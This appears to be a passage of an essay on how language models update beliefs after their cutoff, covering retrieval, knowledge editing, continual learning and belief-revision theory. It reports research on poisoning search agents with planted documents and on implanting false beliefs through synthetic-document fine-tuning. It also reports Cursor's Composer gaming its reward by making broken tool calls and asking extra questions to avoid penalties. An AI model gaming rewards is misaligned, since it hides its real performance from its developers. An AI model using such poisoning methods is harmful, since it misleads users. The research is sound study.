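Whether a report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the event was beforehand, and for a change of chief executive that depends on how much time has passed. At the rate assumed earlier, one change every five years or 0.2 a year, the chance that Adams has left 1.5 years after the cutoff is

1 − exp(−0.2 × 1.5) = 1 − exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.26

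The odds of a change are therefore 0.26 to 0.74, or about 0.35. Now the model reads a report that Baker has taken over. Suppose such a report is 50 times likelier to appear if there was a change than if there wasn't. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by 50:

0.35 × 50 ≈ 17.5, which is a probability of 17.5 / 18.5 ≈ 0.95

Another model has the same weights but assumes that almost no time has passed since its training. If it allows for only 18 days, it starts with a 1% chance of a change. The same report then gives

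(0.01 / 0.99) × 50 ≈ 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51 / 1.51 ≈ 0.34

So one model should answer "Baker" and the other should stay with "Adams", although both read the same words and gave them the same weight. The second model is mistaken only about the date, and it would need another independent report of the same quality to reach 96%.

Mistaking the date can also weaken the report as evidence. A model that is sure it is still June 2025 may treat an article dated March 2026 as a forgery, as Gemini 3 did when Karpathy showed it proof of the year. A forged article is not 50 times more likely to appear if Baker has taken over. A model less sure of the date could instead infer from the same article that at least nine months had passed.

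Real models don't calculate with Bayes' theorem, but they do respond to how plausible a claim already was. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same question and model, a wrong value was more persuasive the more support the model had given it beforehand. The theorem predicts an effect in the same direction.

To test the effect of the date, Ahmed and colleagues showed models an old document twice for each of 50 reversals, once with a date on which its advice still applied and once with a later date. Changing only the date made little difference to the answers. When the researchers also included in the prompt the time at which the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

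They conclude that capable models can use such information but don't reliably infer it from dates. That is fair, though the test with dates alone is harder than the test with an expiry date, which only requires comparing two dates. An older document is more likely to have been overruled by a court, but its age doesn't prove that it has been, so the old answer may still be the reasonable one.

### Revising the documents when the world changes

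A search engine keeps old pages alongside new ones, so the model has to settle their disagreements again for every question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, proposed settling them once, when a new document arrives. Their method, ERASE, keeps a store of short factual sentences, each with a record of when the system found it to be true or false. It handles a new article in three steps:

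1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the article.
2. A language model decides whether the article supports each fact, contradicts it or leaves it unaffected. The system marks contradicted facts as false from that date, or rewrites them if the model can infer a true replacement.
3. The language model extracts new facts from the article, and the system adds them to the store.

If the article reports Baker's appointment, ERASE should mark "Adams heads the company" as false from the date of the article, or rewrite it to name Baker. The weights don't change in either case. Marking the claim as false keeps a record of when it was true, which in effect turns an undated claim into a dated one.

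Li and colleagues tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles in date order, with questions whose answers changed over time, and on invented conversations between two people whose jobs and hobbies changed. On the news and the simpler conversations, ERASE beat ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral 8x7B and by 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B. After all the articles had arrived, Mixtral could also answer more questions about the original situation with ERASE (64.8%) than with ordinary retrieval (58.2%).

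Breaking conversations into short facts loses some detail, so Mixtral's accuracy on facts that never changed fell from 86.0% to 82.0%. ERASE also had trouble inferring what else a new fact changes. If Bob mentions that he has left Microsoft for Google, then Jane at Microsoft is no longer his colleague, although nobody has said so. On facts that had changed once in conversations of this kind, Mixtral scored 20.1% with ERASE, 20.9% with ordinary retrieval, and 43.2% with the whole conversation in context. In a sample of news questions, errors occurred most often because the first step, the search, had missed a stored fact that needed changing. Both models date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger one would probably infer more of the consequences, but it still couldn't correct a sentence that the search didn't retrieve.

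### Whether this is belief updating

The best reason to call a changed answer in the context an updated belief is that evidence produces the change and other answers change with it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a question with a hint at its answer. When the accompanying passages didn't settle the question, three of the models repeated a wrong hint about 31% of the time on average. When the passages contained decisive evidence, none of the 180 responses to prompts with a hint repeated it, so the models weren't simply echoing the prompt. The evidence that other answers change too is more mixed. A reader who believed that Bob had moved to Google would stop listing Jane as his colleague, but Mixtral usually didn't, even with the full conversation in its context.

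One objection is that a false document can change a model's answer as well as a true one can. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports. None reached a particular false conclusion on their own, but after the researchers planted a single misleading document, the agents reached it 54.7% of the time on average. Planting five documents raised this only to 58.3%.

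But this alone can't show that the agents have no beliefs, because people believe convincing lies too. The relevant question is whether models respond differently to good and bad evidence when something distinguishes the two. GPT-5.1 does so when its weights contain the right answer, and the models Hu and colleagues tested do so when they can see where a page comes from. They do this unreliably and rely partly on labels that anyone can fake, which is a reason to call them gullible, but being gullible is compatible with having beliefs.

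Distinguishing belief from compliance is harder. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that reads a document claiming that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If the model then repeats the claim when asked, its answer alone doesn't show whether its belief has changed or it is only reporting what it read. The paper describes such cases with terms from the logical theory of belief revision, but doesn't claim that models work that way internally.

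Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues had models write out the answer the document implied, the answer they would have given themselves, and how they resolved the conflict. They then inserted mistakes into this reasoning or cut it short. Gemini 2.5 Flash's final answers depended heavily on the reasoning, while the Claude models' answers depended on it much less.

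A better test would check whether the model uses the news in a task that doesn't ask about it. After the model has read the report about Baker, a user could ask it for a letter to the head of the company, or a list of possible conference speakers, without mentioning the report. A model that had taken the report as information about the world would address the letter to Baker, while one that was only complying with a reading task would have little reason to. Helton's distinction between believing and supposing depends on such differences. A model could pass this test for some facts and fail it for others.

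The other main objection is that the change ends when the text leaves the context. Stored memory weakens this objection. If software saves the note "Baker has headed the company since March 2026" and adds it to the context of later conversations, the correction outlasts the conversation in which the user made it, whether or not the note counts as part of the believer.

Relying on a note still differs from changing one's mind. The note has to override the weights again in every conversation, and it can fail to do so if the software doesn't retrieve it or the model relies on it too little. It also helps only the user whose conversations it came from and, like Otto's notebook, becomes outdated unless something like ERASE revises it.

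Memory also makes false documents more dangerous. A model without memory loses a hoax about Baker when the conversation ends, but a system with memory can bring the hoax into every later conversation as something it has already accepted. Li and colleagues warn that their method would spread a planted falsehood the same way it spreads a correction, by rewriting true facts to agree with the falsehood.

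## Whether changing the weights solves the problem

If the weights themselves favoured "Baker", the context would not need a note to override them. Developers can try to achieve this in three ways. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little further, for instance on articles about Baker's appointment. Knowledge editing alters one stored fact by calculating a change to a small part of the weights. Continued training resumes next-word prediction on billions of words collected after the cutoff.

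### What a full update requires

Getting the model to write "Baker" is only the start. After a full update, it would answer all of these questions correctly:

1. "Who heads the company?" The answer is Baker.
2. "Who was head before Baker?" The answer is Adams, so the model has to keep the old fact as a fact about the past.
3. "Whom does the finance chief report to?" The answer is Baker again, even if no article about the appointment mentioned the finance chief.

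The update also has to leave alone whatever Baker's appointment didn't affect, such as where Adams was born and who heads other companies.

Researchers have written sets of questions to test such consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the six criteria of a widely used set, RippleEdits. They include whether the new fact still holds when its subject is called by another name, whether it combines correctly with other facts, and whether other facts about the subject are preserved.

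Many tests of editing use invented changes, so they can't cover the question about Baker's predecessor. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, give the example of an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania. The country never moved, so no date separates the old fact from the new one.

### Changing one layer

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes a single layer of the model. Part of that layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights, W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that such a matrix can serve as a memory that maps keys to values. For Adams's company, the key k is the pattern of activations that the company's name produces,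 and the value Wk is the output that leads the model to write "Adams".

ROME first searches for a value v* that would make the model write "Baker". It then adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*. The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying Δ by k gives v* − Wk, the difference between the new output and the old one. Multiplying Δ by a key at right angles to k gives zero, so subjects with very different keys keep their old values. A matrix made by multiplying one column by one row has rank one, hence the name. ROME's own formula also uses statistics about other subjects' keys so that the edit changes those subjects' values less.

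At the time, ROME looked much better than fine-tuning. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it gave the new answer every time but got nearly 90% of the questions about similar subjects wrong. Such a model might name Baker as the head of other companies too. ROME changed the intended fact, even when the question was reworded, and did much less damage to facts about similar subjects.

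But the formula contains no date. The key comes from the company's name, which also appears in "In 2024 the head of the company was", so the edit could easily make the model complete that sentence with "Baker" as well.

Later tests were much less favourable to editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that earlier studies had often tested a model with the same prompt they had used to edit it. In more realistic tests, the best methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average, and they failed badly when researchers made many edits in a row. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated questions, and edited models tended to give the new answer even though it was now wrong. For example, a model edited to say that Baker heads the company might still answer "Baker" when asked who does *not* head it. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts.

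### Facts that a model can state but not use

The newest test of consequences, in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026), separates two kinds of question that earlier scores had combined. The answer to "Whom does the finance chief report to?" is Baker, the name that the training taught the model to write. To answer "Where did the head of the company go to university?", the model has to connect the head of the company to Baker and then recall Baker's university, which it may have learned years ago.

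Fine-tuned models did well when the answer was the new name, getting 81% to 89% right in one group of tests. When they had to use the new name to recall another fact, all three models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, got only 30% right. Yet they could state the new fact at least 97% of the time, and before the edit they had known at least 86% of the other facts.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. CaKE is fine-tuning with extra practice questions that another language model writes. The last two columns give the share of other previously known facts that the model still got right. "Similar" facts are of the same kind as the changed one. For example, if the changed fact is who heads one company, similar facts would include who heads other companies.

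| Method | Questions that go through the changed fact | Similar facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71% | 66% | 92% |

According to Shi, the failure occurs because fine-tuning mainly changes the model's final output. To answer the question about the university, a model needs to represent Baker in its middle layers at the words "the head of the company", so that later layers can find facts about Baker. After fine-tuning, the middle-layer representation of that phrase usually stays closer to the old name than to the new one.

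To check this, Shi replaced the activations at that phrase with those the original model produces when it reads the new name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in version of the questions, this raised the scores of Qwen2.5 models trained by other methods from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. So the models could still combine facts, and what had been missing was a usable representation of the new one. LEGIBLE builds the same correction into training by adding this penalty:

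‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h stands for the activations at the end of a description such as "the head of the company", and e for the original model's activations when it reads "Baker" in the sentence "This is about Baker". A similar penalty discourages changes to the activations for other companies' descriptions. With LEGIBLE, models used the new facts more often than they had used their original ones.

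Shi didn't let the models write out their reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers can first write "Baker" and then recall where Baker studied, so the problem is probably smaller in current products. Still, a model that writes "Baker" while its middle layers encode Adams has been only partly updated, and a user who asked only for the name wouldn't notice.

Shi also tested AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. Models edited with it kept more than 90% of the other facts, but they answered only 2% to 12% of questions that referred to the edited subject indirectly. Suppose a company's finance chief is called Foster and a user asks whom Foster reports to. The question doesn't contain the company's name, so an edit attached to that name would rarely take effect.

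Shi changed most facts one at a time. Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts at once, about invented but plausible events between 2030 and 2035. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 12% of questions correctly after either of two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, and about 63% with the best method of supplying the facts in the prompt. It reached 74% with the researchers' own method, which trained it on synthetic news articles and then on pairs of better and worse answers. This method's advantage was largest on questions about an event's consequences. It did worse than prompting on exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed, until the researchers also retrieved ten relevant facts for each question.

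### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues asked when an implanted fact behaves like one that a model learned in its original training. They looked for three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that don't ask about it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
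- Internal representation: the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. These ranged from plausible news ("Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS") to absurd physics (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each fact, they compared a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text because otherwise the model brought up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

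One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers tested generality by asking the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They tested robustness by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, or by having a Claude model argue against the fact over four turns.

| Method | Used in other tasks | Kept under challenge | Resembles genuine knowledge inside the model |
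|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often abandoned | On an ordinary truth probe, but not on a stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, except for absurd claims | Usually, except for some absurd claims | On an ordinary probe, and for the most plausible claims on a stricter one |

The stricter probe was a classifier trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed on all the invented events from after the cutoff and on three of the five from before it. Longer reasoning didn't help the model detect the falsehoods either. A reasoning model compared both oven temperatures, identified 350°F as the common advice, and chose 450°F.

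Baker's appointment most resembles the events after the cutoff, but the results for those events are the hardest to interpret. Most of the real events were surprising, like the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was that they hadn't happened. The original model already tended to favour the false version, so training could change little.

Some implanted facts also had an effect in one setting but not another. A model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

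After training on documents, the model uses the fact when nobody has mentioned it, which comes closest to what the earlier test with a letter to the head of the company was meant to detect. A good system prompt has the same effect, and the two methods differ mainly when somebody challenges the fact.

Robustness isn't always a good sign, though. In these experiments the debater was right, and the trained models often responded with supporting details from their synthetic documents. By Helton's requirement that beliefs be revisable, an implanted claim that survived every good argument would be less like a belief, despite its perfect robustness score.

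### What the new text costs

Changing the weights for one fact can change others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the result of an edit as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

F stands for the facts the model represented before, ΔF for the intended change, and R(ΔF) for everything else that changed with it. Some of these side effects concern the same person or company, while others concern subjects that merely have similar activations. The damage tends to be local. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and all eight reduced accuracy most on closely related topics. Removing virology, for example, can make a model worse at questions about allergies.

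Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also lead it to make things up. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly during fine-tuning than facts that fitted what it had already learned. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more false answers to other questions. One explanation is that such training rewards the model for stating things its weights don't yet support.

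Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when they asked questions that no model could answer, such as questions about events they had never described. Llama declined 81% of these before training and 69% after training on the new events alone. Mixing in general training examples raised this to 83%. OLMo 3 fell from 77% to 63%, and the same mixing raised it only to 66%. But the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 4B, became better at declining.

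Large-scale continued training seems to do less harm than older research on forgetting suggests. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each, on educational web text from crawls made after the models' cutoffs, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, and five improved on earlier events. Average scores on thirteen general tests hardly changed.

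Many answers changed in each direction, which the averages don't show. On multiple-choice questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 11.8% and from right to wrong on 6.0%. On true-or-false questions, the figures were 25.3% and 13.1%. Some of these changes must be due to guessing, since a model that guessed at random both times would change a quarter of its true-or-false answers in each direction. The Llama models, which had already been trained on much more text for their size, mostly gained less.

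Öncel and colleagues attribute the good retention to repetition. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new, and earlier crawls had covered the rest. This repetition helps a model remember the past, but it can make it harder for the model to learn that Baker has replaced Adams. A crawl's date is the date on which software copied the pages, and a page copied in April 2026 may have been online since 2015. The training data from such a crawl would include a few articles about Baker among many old ones in which Adams still heads the company.

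A fact seems harder to replace when more old text repeats it. Zheng and colleagues studied facts whose subject and original answer appear together in at least a thousand Wikipedia articles. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on false replacements for these facts, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. The replacements were absurd, such as the United Kingdom moving to Oceania, so a real change of chief executive should be easier to learn. But if the previous chief executive was famous and held the job for twenty years, a great deal of old text would still name them.

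*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) studied real changes using four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. It updated Qwen3 8B with 500 changed facts at each step and also tested it on unchanged facts, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. One method trained the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, which ought to protect old knowledge, but its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, did better but gained only 1.6 percentage points on average. Rewriting the prompt without changing the weights produced the largest gain on changed facts, though it also lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.32 to 0.26.

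The paper calls the failure to replace an outdated fact "catastrophic memorizing". It used a fairly small model that didn't reason before answering, so larger ones may do better. But changing only "Adams" to "Baker" is harder than adding knowledge about a new subject, because the method has to identify which of the model's facts have expired and leave the others alone.

### Continual learning in late 2026

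Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while it is in use, but not all companies use the term to mean changing the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses it for any lasting improvement from experience, including saved notes and revised instructions.

As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading general chatbots still run on frozen weights between releases. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, described them the same way in early 2026. Developers bring in newer text mainly by releasing a new model.

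*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, which matters more than the computing time. Safety reviews, test results and outside approvals refer to one set of weights, so they no longer strictly apply once those weights change. At Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point about safety tests, according to Transformer.

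The programming tool Cursor is the clearest exception among successful products. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer, and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version of Composer, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an index of coding agents.

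Composer learns from whether people keep its code and whether they complain, which is different from learning the news. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked users more and more clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

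Researchers are also trying new designs, such as Google's Titans, which pairs a frozen main model with a small memory module that changes its own weights when the incoming text is surprising. This partly meets Sutton's demand that a system in use learn from its prediction errors, though the errors are still about text. Another Google design, Nested Learning, gives some layers weights that change quickly and others weights that change slowly. The largest model built on it had 1.3 billion weights, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just forgets a little less. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, similarly treats the weights as slow learning and the context as fast learning.

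In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model change its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model, which has 27 billion weights, used its graded answers to mathematics problems to find an internal direction that separated finished answers from those that had run out of space. It weakened that direction and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. Downes (2026), in a comment on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day regard the paper as a major turning point. The edit made the model better at finishing its answers but taught it nothing about events since its cutoff.

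Frequent updates would make stale answers much rarer if they worked. At the rate assumed earlier, one change of chief executive every five years, the chance that Adams has left within a month of the last update is

1 − exp(−0.2 / 12) ≈ 0.017

That is less than 2%, compared with 26% after a year and a half. A monthly update would barely help with a fact that changes every hour, such as a share price, so the product would still need retrieval.

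### What selects the changes

The methods that write "Baker" into the weights could just as well write "Davis", who never worked there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that the new answer is always false in CounterFact, the set of edits that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME. This is sensible, because a false answer must then have come from the edit and not from what the model had already learned. But it also means that ROME succeeded on that test by making a model give false answers.

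A model learns a claim more firmly when the claim is plausible, but plausibility is a poor guide to truth. Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents implanted believable falsehoods more firmly than absurd ones. A true report of an astonishing event, such as the capture of Maduro, may therefore be harder to train into a model than a mundane falsehood about the same week.

Nozick's sensitivity condition can apply to an update as well as to a search. An update meets it if the weights would not have changed to "Baker" had the company kept Adams. That depends on whoever or whatever chose the training material. A developer who had read the company's announcement would not have made the change without it, but an employee who wanted to embarrass the company could have made the same change with the same software even if Adams had stayed.

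Nobody checks claims one by one during continued training. As in the original training, facts affect the weights only through what people write, so someone who published enough false articles could also shift the weights. When training relies on users' reactions, the result depends largely on what users can judge. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but a user who asks who heads a company usually doesn't know the answer and may reward "Adams" if it sounds confident, even if it is wrong.

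Grading a model's answers is the most direct way to select for truth, but somebody must already have the right answers. In the Wikipedia experiment, volunteers had supplied them by correcting the encyclopedia. If such a system tracks who heads the company, it does so because the volunteers read the news. Shanahan is therefore right that keeping the weights accurate this way does not give the model its own access to the world.

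A model could also search for reports itself, judge which ones to believe, and train on those. This would be much closer to what people do, and the weights would track the facts about as well as the model judges evidence. But each mistake would affect its later judgements. Sun and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V3 that a confident mistake is harder to correct than an unsure one, so a model that had trained itself on a hoax about Davis might be harder to correct than one that had only read it.

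## How people update beliefs, and where a frozen model differs

People also hold on to mistaken beliefs, so it would be unfair to judge a frozen model against a perfect reasoner. Logicians have worked out how a perfect reasoner would update its beliefs when it gets new information, and psychologists have studied how people do it.

### Revising and updating

The dominant logical theory dates from 1985 and goes by the name AGM, from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows from them. To accept a new sentence p, the person first gives up whatever implies that p is false, and then adds p:

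K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ÷ means removing a sentence and + means adding one. The person should give up as little as possible, and nothing if p contradicts none of their beliefs.

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that these rules suit only revision, in which someone learns more about a world that has stayed the same. When someone learns that the world has changed, they should update their beliefs, which requires different rules. Raising Joe's salary by 5% in a database is an update, since the old figure was correct until then.

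The standard example concerns a woman who knows that exactly one of two things, a book and a magazine, is on the table.

| What she considered possible | She learns that the book was there all along (revision) | She learns that someone has since made sure the book is there (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Still possible | Still possible |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Impossible | Now both are on the table |
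| What she should conclude | The magazine is not on the table | The magazine may or may not be on the table |

Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* describes revision as selecting among possible worlds. An update instead changes each possible world into the nearest one that fits the new information.

The wording of the example matters because if someone had to carry the book to the table, the book wasn't there before, so the magazine was, and presumably still is. *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) gives Katsuno and Mendelzon's own version, which avoids this problem because a robot is ordered to put the book on the floor and can obey by doing nothing if the book is already there.

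The sentence "Baker heads the company" could report a change or correct a mistake. A reader who revises concludes that she was wrong about Adams and may also name Baker as the head in June 2025, while a reader who updates keeps Adams for June 2025 and names Baker for the present. Knowledge editing has the same problem. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" lacks context, so it could mean that someone moved the tower or that it never stood in Seattle. Developers want an update but get something closer to a revision. According to *PRISM Edit* (2026), standard editing methods often replace a model's answers for different dates with the single new answer, which damages its recall of the past.

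Attaching dates to claims removes much of the difficulty. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, argue that revision can work in a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence stays fixed, as it does for "At time 0 the block is on the table". They show that once every sentence has a time attached, updating comes very close to revision. "Adams headed the company in June 2025" doesn't conflict with "Baker headed it in December 2026", so a system that stored dated claims could add the one about Baker without removing the one about Adams.

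Friedman and Halpern also show that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for updating make the strong assumption that a surprising report always reflects a recent change. Someone who followed these rules and learned only in December that Baker was in charge would conclude that Adams had just left, even though he left in March. Someone who only updated could also never discover that a belief had been false from the start. A sensible reasoner needs both revision and update, and *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* argues that it isn't always possible to tell which one a change of mind involves.

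AGM also requires a reasoner to accept any new information, so the reasoner would believe a hoax about Davis as readily as the truth about Baker. Later versions of the theory let the reasoner reject sentences that aren't credible, and *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) applies this idea to updates. But somebody still has to specify which sentences are credible. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture could satisfy such rules if they didn't count the capture as credible.

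### Whether language models respect the difference

A researcher could test this directly by giving a model both versions of the story and asking after each one where the magazine is. The closest existing tests check whether a model detects that a later event has made an earlier statement out of date.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 pairs of remarks hidden in long records of conversations between a user and an assistant. In one pair, the user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The later remark doesn't contradict the earlier one, but an assistant should no longer suggest cycling to work. For each pair, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, made a request that assumed it did, and made another that mentioned neither remark, such as a request for a commuting plan.

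Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The table shows Gemini's results. In the "same fact" pairs, both remarks were about the same thing, such as the city where the user lived. In the "related fact" pairs, the model had to work out that a change in one thing affected another, as with the leg and the bicycle.

| Question | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
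| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes it does | 30% | 14% |
| A request that mentions neither remark | 71% | 55% |

The model could usually identify an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it seldom flagged one that the user took for granted.

Some of the pairs are less clear-cut than the scoring implies. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The answer scored as correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a person might reasonably guess that the user was on holiday. The logical rules don't help with such cases, because they require a reasoner to change as little as possible, and working out the smallest change takes knowledge of scorpions, or of legs and bicycles.

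### When the evidence turns out to be worthless

Sometimes people learn that their reason for a belief was bad without learning that the belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel. She should stop believing that Cleopatra had children, but she has no reason to conclude that Cleopatra was childless.

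People find it hard to give up a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was false. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to pick the genuine suicide note from each of 25 pairs. They told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 10 right, regardless of how they had done. Then they admitted that they had made up the scores. The students who had been given the high score still rated their own ability higher than the other students rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

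Corrections of stories have a similar weakness. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that someone had carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still mentioned the paint when they explained the smoke or the heat. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that corrected misinformation can affect people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect.

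How often people keep using misinformation after a correction depends heavily on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 65% of the people who read a plain correction of the warehouse story acknowledged the correction and still referred to the misinformation at least once. With a story about a van crash, only 22% did. Explaining that the original claim was an honest error raised the warehouse figure to 81%, while explaining that it was a lie lowered it to 50%. *Did he or didn't he?* found mixed evidence for the effect in three experiments on impressions of a person. Participants read statements about a man called John and then, in some cases, a retraction of the worst one.

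These experiments all test revision, not updating, because the closet never contained any paint. There is some reason to expect people to be better at updating. A correction that rules out the paint leaves the reader with no explanation for the fire, and Johnson and Seifert found that corrections worked better when they supplied another cause. The news that Baker has replaced Adams leaves no such gap, and nobody has to admit they were wrong about Adams.

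Language models show something like continued influence within a single conversation. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly changed one value in a model's context and asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from the small model Qwen2.5 7B, 331 were earlier values of the same item. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's activations in dialogues about a user's changing preferences. When Qwen answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. So the newer information was in the activations but didn't determine the answer, much as readers of the warehouse story remember the correction but still mention the paint.

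Labelling the old information as old didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues took a sentence that explicitly described a preference as a past one and moved it closer to the question. Qwen then gave an old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never did so in that test. Newer models failed only on much harder material, which few people could follow without pencil and paper. After reading logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18.

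Models can also make the opposite mistake from Ross's students and give up a conclusion too easily. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose among three candidates by taking the one with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the models correctly chose the candidate with priority, the researchers withdrew the statement that this candidate had priority. If another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time. If the candidate they had already chosen also had the highest score, they kept the correct answer only 46.7% of the time. Letting them write a brief reason first raised this to 74.5%.

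A model may take the withdrawal, followed by the same question again, as a hint that its answer was wrong, as people sometimes do when a teacher repeats a question. The models in this experiment had between 4 and 32 billion weights, so larger ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that a change of answer doesn't always mean a model has weighed the evidence. A model that drops "Adams" whenever a user doubts one article about him is reacting to the doubt, even when a dozen other articles support that answer.

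### People with access to the news

Access to current information doesn't keep people's beliefs current. In 2017 the Gapminder Foundation put twelve questions about global trends to nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries. People averaged about two correct answers, fewer than the four expected from guessing at random among the three options for each question. Only 7% knew that the share of the world's population living in extreme poverty had almost halved in twenty years.

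In *Factfulness* (2018), Rosling attributed people's wrong answers about the world partly to outdated knowledge from school and partly to a taste for dramatic stories. He had at first blamed only the outdated knowledge. Many of the wrong answers support his later view. The belief that extreme poverty has almost doubled, for example, can't be outdated, because it was never correct.

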